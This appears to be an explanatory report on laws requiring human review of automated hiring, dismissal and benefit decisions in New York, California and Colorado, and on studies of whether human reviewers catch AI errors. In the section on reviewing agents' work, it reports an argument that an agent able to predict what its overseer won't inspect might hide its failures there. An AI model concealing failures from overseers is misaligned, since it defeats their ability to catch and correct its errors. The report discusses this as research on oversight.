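City inspectors can demand records that students cannot, but New York's inspectors found little. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

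The shortage of complaints is unsurprising. Candidates who do not know that software scored them have no reason to complain, and an employer that ignores the law probably has not sent the notice that would tell them.

### California's privacy rules: a reviewer who removes the duties

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses that earn more than about $28 million a year, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They cover software only when a business relies on its output for a significant decision and no person is involved in making it.

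The regulations count a reviewer as involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently based on that analysis. This is stricter than New York's test, under which a recruiter could give a score slightly less weight than an interview without understanding what the score measured. An employer could prove the reviewer's knowledge with training records and their authority with a job description, but it would be much harder to prove that the reviewer analysed a particular application.

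An employer that passes the test is exempt from the duties to explain as well as the limits on automation, as under the Amsterdam court's reading of European law. One that fails must notify people before using the software, tell them on request how it reached its output, and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

The regulations exempt some admission and hiring assessments from the opt-out and appeal requirements. The exemption applies if a business uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A company could therefore let an unattended AI agent score a programming test and reject everyone below the pass mark without offering an appeal. It would still have to give notice and explain the result.

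Much like Huq's proposal, this exception replaces the right to a human decision with a requirement that the machine work properly. That is reasonable for a programming test, where the code either runs or fails, but riskier for software that predicts success in a job, because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

### SB 947: checking a dismissal against the same data

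A different California law covers people who already have the job. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on automated dismissals in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney then introduced SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the country in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). It covers public and private employers and forbids them to use software to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as race, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. Its rules on human review apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone.

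The statute, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets an employer's duties by how much it relies on software. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. An employer that relies less on software has none of these duties.

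The act does not define either word. Suppose an employer weights a productivity score at 45 per cent, a supervisor's evaluation at 30 and attendance at 25. The score has the largest weight, so under New York's approach the employer relies primarily on it. But the other two factors together outweigh it, so an employer could argue that it does not rely primarily on the score. Until a court or the state's Labor Commissioner settles the question, employers will choose the reading that suits them.

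The reviewer must corroborate the decision using either data "collected or used to produce" the system's output or other relevant information, so the act does not strictly require a reviewer to look beyond the system's own data. It lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, examples of the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as other information the reviewer may use. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) told employers that a manager "will need to review" these records, which would be good practice but is more than the act requires.

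Software might recommend dismissing a warehouse worker because a scanner recorded 60 items an hour against a target of 100. A manager might then open the scanner's log, see the same figure and confirm the dismissal. But if the scanner had missed four items in every ten, the worker had in fact met the target. The manager would have checked the recommendation against the same faulty data that produced it, much as Michigan's investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the software. Looking at the packed orders or talking to the supervisor would have exposed the fault.

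An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this more reliably. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, that version required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information whenever an employer used software to assist in such a decision. As the bill progressed, legislators also removed workers' right to sue under it and replaced their right to a copy of twelve months of their data with the right to a description.

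The act does, however, bar an employer from using the output to discipline or dismiss an employee if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. This goes further than most rules on human review, which require only that a reviewer be able to disagree.

The act also shifts the burden of proof. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The clause is carelessly drafted. It opens by referring to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to termination. Deactivation is what companies such as Uber call closing a driver's account, and earlier versions of the bill covered it. An employer might argue that the clause does not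 cover ordinary dismissals, although its closing words mention termination.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. On a purely financial calculation, an employer will carry out a real review if

pF > c

where *p* is the chance of having to pay, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of the review. If a review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $50 an hour, *c* is $25, and the chance of paying must exceed 5 per cent. New York's record suggests that this is optimistic. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which would make a violation considerably more expensive. But a manager who clicks a button marked "corroborated" costs the employer almost nothing, and makes the violation harder to find.

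### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

In Colorado, an employer has to explain what the manager did besides looking at the score. The state passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Unlike California's regulations, it covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It does not mention occupational licences, so an electrician wrongly refused a licence by a board's software might have to argue that licensing is an essential government service.

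The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by limiting the options. Only the employer knows how its managers used a score, so the applicant or the state would struggle to prove either point. The act lets the attorney general adopt presumptions to address this.

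On 19 November 2026, the attorney general adopted rules that presume material influence if a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Once a recruiter has seen a score, the employer has to show that it did not materially influence the decision.

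To rebut the presumption, the employer can produce evidence that the person who decided independently analyzed substantial information other than the output. It can also produce evidence that this person had enough time, the authority to conduct such a review, and expertise in the subject, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in a comment that Staney quotes, warns that an employer cannot rebut the presumption merely by saying that a human made the final decision.

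The presumption seems to have broadened during the rulemaking. The attorney general's first draft, published on 11 August, offered two alternative standards for material influence, which the law blog Byte Back (2026) compared. Under either standard, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. The adopted wording that Staney quotes lacks this condition. An employer that rejects a high-scoring candidate would automatically have fallen outside the August presumption, but now has to present the mismatch as evidence.

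### The hiring manager in the Colorado rules

The adopted rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires whoever the software ranked first and considers no other evidence, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

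Suppose this manager has eight candidates, writes notes on each work sample and interview, and hires the person the software ranked third. The notes show that the manager analyzed the candidates independently, and the choice departed from the ranking. If the manager had hired the person ranked first, the notes would still be good evidence, particularly if they discussed something the software had not measured. A manager who judged just as carefully but kept no notes would have difficulty proving it.

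Suppose that 200 people applied and the software chose the eight whom the manager considered. The notes may rebut the presumption for those eight, but nobody wrote anything about the other 192. Under the act, limiting the options expressly counts as affecting a decision. The employer would therefore owe the 192 an explanation, even if the manager treated everyone who reached the interview properly.

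Evidence of how long a review took is more useful for exposing a token review than for proving a real one. A manager who rejected 192 people in ten minutes, or about three seconds each, cannot have analysed their work. But a manager who had the files open for two days may or may not have studied them.

An employer can also avoid the problem by hiding the score until the manager has recorded a decision. The quoted presumption covers outputs that the employer reviews before or during the decision, so a score the manager opens afterwards as a check should not trigger it. Hiding the score does not help if the software has already selected which applications the manager receives.

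The same two managers would fare differently under each of the hiring rules.

| Rule | Manager who interviews, reads work samples and sees the scores | Manager who hires the top-ranked name unread |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules other evidence | Covered |
| California privacy regulations | Not covered, if the manager understands the score and can decide otherwise | Covered, though the exception for hiring assessments may remove the opt-out and the appeal |
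| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Presumed covered until the employer produces evidence of the review | Covered, with no rebuttal |

Colorado's approach is the best of these at separating a careful manager from one who follows the list, because it makes the employer produce evidence about the person who decided. But it does not fully solve New York's problem. If the employer rebuts the presumption, the software falls outside the act, and the employer owes the applicant no notice, explanation or review. An employer confident in its evidence can skip all three from the start, and the applicant will not find out that there was a score. The employer has to produce that evidence only after the attorney general asks for it.

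The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. An AI agent might read 200 applications and write a paragraph about each without scoring any of them. If the agent writes that an applicant shows little evidence of leadership, it has drawn an inference, and the exclusion does not cover an inference that materially influences the outcome. Leaving out the applicant's best job could do as much damage, but it would be much harder to recognise as a judgement.

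### What a rejected applicant can demand

Colorado allows employers to let software reject applicants, but requires disclosure and, for those who ask, an appeal. Within 30 days of an adverse decision that the software materially influenced, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can request "meaningful human review" to the extent "commercially reasonable".

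The act defines such a review in more detail than European law does. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training in how to review it, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider any relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". Developers must supply instructions for the review and disclose known limitations, so an employer should know more about its software than the banks knew about SCHUFA's credit scores.

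The act does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the original decision. A manager who rejected an applicant because of a score could apparently review that rejection too, unless the rules or the employer's policy prevent it.

The rules say that AI "may not assist" in the review. This restriction was already in the August draft, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Without it, an employer could have a second system check the first and pay a person to sign the result. But it also deprives reviewers of some useful help, such as a program that searches a long employment history for the document the applicant mentioned. Employers may also dispute how far the restriction reaches, since the act does not count a tool that only summarises or translates as automated decision-making technology. It would also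 be difficult to stop a reviewer from pasting the file into a chatbot, as it is with an English examiner working at home.

The employer must answer a request for more information within 15 days. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Suppose an employer rejects someone on 4 January 2027 and sends the disclosure on the last permitted day, 3 February. If the applicant asks for a review that day, the employer has until 20 March to finish it, 75 days after the rejection. A bank can still grant a loan at that point, but an employer will usually have filled the job. The review is therefore more likely to correct the employer's next decision about the applicant than the one being reviewed.

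### Penalties, and a court order that delays them

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Violating them is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A $25 review, as in the Californian example, would be worth its cost if skipping it carried about a one in 800 chance of the maximum penalty.

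An employer may pay nothing for a first violation. Until 2030, if a violation can be cured, the attorney general must send the employer a notice and can sue only if the employer has not cured it within 60 days. An employer that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law has no right to this period. An employer can easily cure a missing disclosure by sending it late. If a reviewer approved rejections without reading the files, the employer can order new reviews, but it cannot give the applicants jobs that other people now hold.

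The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. That is about 16 extra hours a week to supervise all the employers, landlords, lenders and other organisations that the act covers. The department can also assign existing staff, but it will probably depend on complaints, as New York's did. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the department has brought and how many cure periods it has offered, so the public will be able to see how much it does.

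Employers must keep compliance records for at least three years. The act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of mitigation changes, all of which describe the software. An employer that kept only these could show which program had ranked an applicant but might be unable to show that anyone had read the application.

The attorney general cannot currently enforce the act, so nobody can yet penalise an employer that ignores its duties, which are still due to begin on 1 January 2027. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Tech Jack Solutions, the attorney general agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, more than two weeks before the governor signed the replacement. The court's order still applies, and Staney wrote on 3 December that it would last until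 two weeks after the judge rules. The rules had been adopted by that date but were not yet final.

### Objections from business

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected to both the timetable and the presumption. It asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only a statement that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw said was not binding and did not define "egregious". The attorney general had also published no estimate of compliance costs. Technology companies and banks made similar complaints about the timetable at a hearing on 26 October and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For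 Longer Compliance Window*.

The complaint about time has merit. The attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before they were due to take effect, which is too little time for an employer to train reviewers and change its record-keeping properly. But employers have known the act's definition of meaningful human review since May, and the cure period and the court order both give them extra time. The worry about conflicting laws is weaker, at least for lenders, because a notice under federal credit law also satisfies the act if it contains the required information.

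Crenshaw also argued that the presumption in the October draft went further than the statute. The act covers an output only if it is a real factor and affects the outcome, but a manager may see a score and disregard it. The adopted presumption is just as broad, since it applies as soon as the employer reviews the score. But the act expressly authorises presumptions, and this one can be rebutted. It also places the burden on the employer, which, unlike a rejected applicant, can ask managers whether they disregarded a score and keep a note of the answer.

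A more practical objection is that proving a review took place uses up the time the software was supposed to save. In 20 years in recruitment, Staney cannot remember anyone asking recruiters to show how they had decided on a candidate, although employers routinely measured their speed. If a manager needs five minutes to note the reasons for each decision, 200 applicants take nearly 17 hours. A large employer might accept that for a senior post but not for hundreds of junior ones.

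In Colorado, an employer that accepts that its software is covered does not have to prove that a person decided. It can let an AI agent reject applicants unattended, tell them so, and review the cases of those who object. This costs less than paying somebody to approve a list, and it is more honest. But Huq's concern about who appeals applies here too, since an applicant who receives a dozen rejections a week is unlikely to contest many of them.

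### Objections from privacy groups

The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked Colorado for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. But the attorney general could not fix several of the act's weaknesses by rule, because the legislature itself had limited human review to what is commercially reasonable, created the cure period, and declined to give applicants a new right to sue.

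The strongest argument for letting applicants sue is that an attorney general with few staff will not examine many hiring decisions. In a lawsuit, a rejected applicant could demand the manager's notes and the times at which anyone opened the file, and the presumption would work as an ordinary rule of evidence. But employers that feared such suits might write elaborate notes for their lawyers to use, which language models make easy to produce. Most applicants would also have too little money at stake to interest a lawyer unless many of them sued together.

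Applicants can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws. The new act divides fault between the employer and the software's developer according to what each did, and generally voids contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. These rules don't help an applicant whom the software rejected because of a simple mistake, such as a misread date or another person's record. That applicant has a right to a correction and a human review, but depends on the employer to disclose that software was involved.

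## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The test under Colorado's rules is whether a reviewer had the time, expertise and authority to disagree with the software. It is based on the assumption that such a person will notice when the software is wrong and accept its output when it is right. In studies of recruiters, bankers, judges and others, reviewers have mostly done worse than that.

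### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a system decides 200 cases a day and gets 6 of them (3 per cent) wrong. A reviewer checks every case and catches half of the errors, leaving 3, but also overturns 5 per cent of the 194 correct decisions, which adds about 10. The day ends with about 13 errors instead of 6.

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is

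E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

and review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The same comparison decides whether appeals do more good than harm, except that here the reviewer sees every case. In the example, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 3 of the 194 correct decisions to be of any use.

The same reviewer would reduce errors if the machine were less accurate. If the system got 20 per cent of cases wrong, the reviewer would correct 20 of the 40 errors and add 8, leaving 28. This reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when the machine errs in more than one case in eleven. But if the reviewer corrects wrongful refusals and creates wrongful grants, the review in the first example is still worthwhile for anyone who considers a wrongful refusal more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

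These numbers are invented, but they show why an enforcer can't judge the quality of review by how often reviewers override the system. The reviewer in the first example changes about 6 per cent of the system's decisions, which an inspector might take as a sign of independent judgement, but fewer than one in four of those changes is right. A colleague who approves everything unread leaves only 6 errors, fewer than the reviewer does.

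A good reviewer therefore has to override wrong outputs much more often than right ones. Changing how much the reviewer trusts the machine is not enough, because both override rates fall as trust increases.

### Two experiments with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a recommender that favours one race. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Choosing three usually meant picking two from one group and one from the other.

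Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI and set the moderate bias at rates they had measured in real language models. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
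| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor changed their choices a great deal when the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests training as a remedy, because bias fell by 13 per cent among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper itself describes this fall only as a trend, and none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant.

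The participants were not professional recruiters, and some were careless. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 decisions, or 15 per cent, because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The four qualified candidates were interchangeable, so following the AI's advice did not make any single shortlist worse. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers counted hundreds of shortlists. Even a conscientious recruiter would struggle to notice that kind of error while checking one vacancy at a time, and an audit of selection rates would find it more easily.

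The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals and paid them for results (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job. They also received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much of it to return to the lender, which simulated repaying a loan. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other data, and a "fair" version left them out.

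In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

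Reviewers were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women and Germans. When they used the discriminatory program, which strongly favoured men, they preferred men instead. The fair program removed the preference for women but left a nationality bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

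But the professionals did not follow either program closely. When a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms, whereas the Washington participants followed theirs very closely.

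The results may differ because the European professionals had to state their own preferences before seeing any advice, while the Americans had to choose between equally matched candidates under time pressure. In both experiments, people treated good and bad advice alike. In the European one, though, professionals whose pay depended on performance had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory generic program. It predicted hiring performance correctly about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair program, although the researchers had no separate data on which to test either.

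### Explanations that persuade

Regulators often expect an explanation to help a reviewer find mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this in a real MIT Solve competition for health projects. The participants, 72 experts and 156 community screeners according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, judged whether 48 entries should advance. One group worked without AI, another saw pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and a third also saw the model's written reasons.

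Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw an AI's recommendations were 19 per cent more likely to agree with them than people working alone, especially when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. They also failed entries 9 percentage points more often. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made screeners agree even more often but did not improve their decisions.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version of the study, which found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons were less likely to reject the model's advice when it was wrong, so they turned down more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The conference version had found that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, so it is uncertain whether the reasons cancelled the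 whole benefit. Neither version found that giving reasons worked better than giving bare recommendations. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its successors make fewer mistakes but write more convincingly when they are wrong.

Other experiments had similar results. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in a *Nature Medicine* study in which family doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which ordinary users found a language model's account of a prediction more convincing than the technical explanation alone in about nine cases out of ten. But the account also improved their understanding of the model and did not change how often they agreed with it, so a readable explanation need not make people credulous.

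An explanation is most useful to someone who can check it. If a phone company turns a customer away over an unpaid bill, the customer knows whether the bill is theirs, but a reviewer reading a machine's fluent explanation about a stranger usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Automation bias

People with automation bias sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call a commission error. They also sometimes fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which Green describes as an omission error. For example, a reviewer might reject a valid certificate because the software flagged it, or overlook a forged one because the software didn't.

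Experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and studies have found that it persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. In London, police officers whose task was to check live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the actual rate, although they had no orders to follow the system.

Intelligent, diligent people can have this bias too. If a system has been right for weeks, trusting it is a sensible way to save effort, and the habit does no harm until the system is wrong. Experience with bad advice does not reliably correct the bias. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked.

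### Workload, and the Cigna record

A reviewer who wants to judge each case may not have time. Someone reviewing 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, without breaks. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers to university exercises, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human check. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to improve the software's design and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

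The best-known case from outside the laboratory is that of the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX identified tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed off the denials in batches.

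At that rate, doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Some files may have received more time than the average, but at most one in fifty could have received a full minute, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. Such a short average is unusually good evidence that nobody read most of the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment. The point about AI is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the doctors reviewed anything. A patient whose claim is refused after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

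Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims about whether Cigna had followed health plans that called for a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge did not decide whether Cigna was liable.

### Missing information

Michigan's fraud investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the software, so more time would not have helped them much. A reviewer can find an error only if they see something that conflicts with the machine's output. If the machine has also chosen and summarised the evidence, the reviewer may see no such conflict.

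Reviewers also rarely learn whether they were right. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants and heard complaints about the lack of feedback on their own performance and the AI's. The participants wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. They thought they were better than it at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They may be right, but recruiters can't check this if they never learn what became of the applicants they rejected.

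A warning can lead people to override an AI more often but no more accurately if it doesn't give them better information. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted factors relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanation gave people a reason to distrust the system in general but did not show which of its recommendations were wrong.

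### Incentives against disagreement

Some reviewers could find an error but have reasons not to look. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

Financial incentives can also discourage people from examining an AI's reasons. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as lending officers on real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see why an AI considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. They were most likely to decline the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. Giving reviewers access to an AI's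 reasons does not help much if they prefer not to see them.

Reviewers also risk more blame for wrongly overriding the machine than for wrongly agreeing with it, because when they agree they can point to the machine. Under the plan for Michigan's system, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with it. The organisation can still blame the reviewer for a harmful decision, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone predicts, but that threat is later and less certain than a manager's immediate irritation over a disagreement with the machine.

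The problem grows as the machine improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a more reliable system. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an employer pays a bonus *B* for each error that a reviewer catches, and checking a case costs the reviewer effort worth *k*. Checking is worth the effort only if

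B > k / (ec)

If checking a decision takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and catches half the errors, the bonus for each error caught must exceed about $67 when the machine is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and about $667 when it is wrong in 0.3 per cent. The employer also has to know which overrides were correct, or reviewers will earn bonuses by overturning good decisions.

### Reviewing an agent's work

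Most of these experiments asked people to judge a single score or recommendation. An AI agent produces a long sequence of plans, searches and actions, often faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing such a system damages the abilities people need to do it. They base this argument on research into automation, psychology and software design, and ran no experiment of their own.

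The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasion when the machine fails. A benefits officer who only approves an agent's decisions may forget how to work out a benefit, and new staff may never learn. Frequent requests for approval also cause what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

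They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve summaries that look confident and are easy to skim, training may favour such summaries over careful ones, making problems still harder for reviewers to notice. An agent that could predict what its overseer would not inspect might hide its failures there.

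Some of the evidence for this is thin. The claim that skills decline rests partly on programmers' own accounts and on early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential danger and don't show it happening in a working system. The argument about volume is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skills declining. Suppose an agent assessing a nurse's application mistakenly opens another nurse's disciplinary record, then summarizes that record accurately. A reviewer who reads only the summary will find nothing wrong.

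Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent requires the user to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan. A harder objection is that better agents will need less checking. They answer that nobody has shown that technical progress will remove the need for oversight, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. That is a good reason to keep some oversight, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every decision, because as errors become rarer, a reviewer who overrides the agent is more likely to be reversing a correct decision.

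### When reviewers help, and when they choose worse

Reviewers sometimes catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children the authorities will later remove from their homes. Staff deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate overrode many of the tool's errors. Having the report itself as well as the tool's score probably helped them. The Parliament Magazine adds that millions of people have easily spotted factual errors made by chatbots. Users who already know the answer, or can look it up, don't need to understand how a chatbot works to spot such errors.

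Reviewers' effort also seems to matter. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the MIT Solve study, tracked how screeners moved the mouse. Screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overrode it more often. This suggests that they scrutinized its decisions more closely, though their overrides were not necessarily correct.

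Most generally, the value of human review depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The survey cited in *Humanwashing* found that combining the two led to losses where the AI alone was better and gains where the person alone was better, because people who are good at a task also tend to know when to take advice. Review is therefore most valuable where an organisation has the weakest case for using the machine.

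In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. People hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it. Managers who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one hired people who left sooner.

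The economists found no sign that the people managers hired this way made up for their shorter service by being more productive. Green cites evidence that American judges also often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These overrides are real exercises of judgement, so a rule that requires meaningful human review would count them as compliance.

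### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's review of human-oversight policies, published in a law journal in 2022, predates the widespread use of language models. He collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that a person kept discretion over the decision, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

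Green argued that none of these approaches had good evidence behind it. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a nominal reviewer. Discretion lets people override the machine, but they tend to do it badly. He also doubted the usual requirements for meaningful involvement. Reviewers were often already free to disagree with the machine, which had not improved results. Explanations often increased misplaced trust, and people struggled to weigh other information properly after seeing a score.

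Green warns that a review requirement can give cover to a flawed algorithm. He discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so. He thinks officials who trust an algorithm only when people will frequently override it should improve it or stop using it.

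Green proposed moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suited the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight worked. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He based this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

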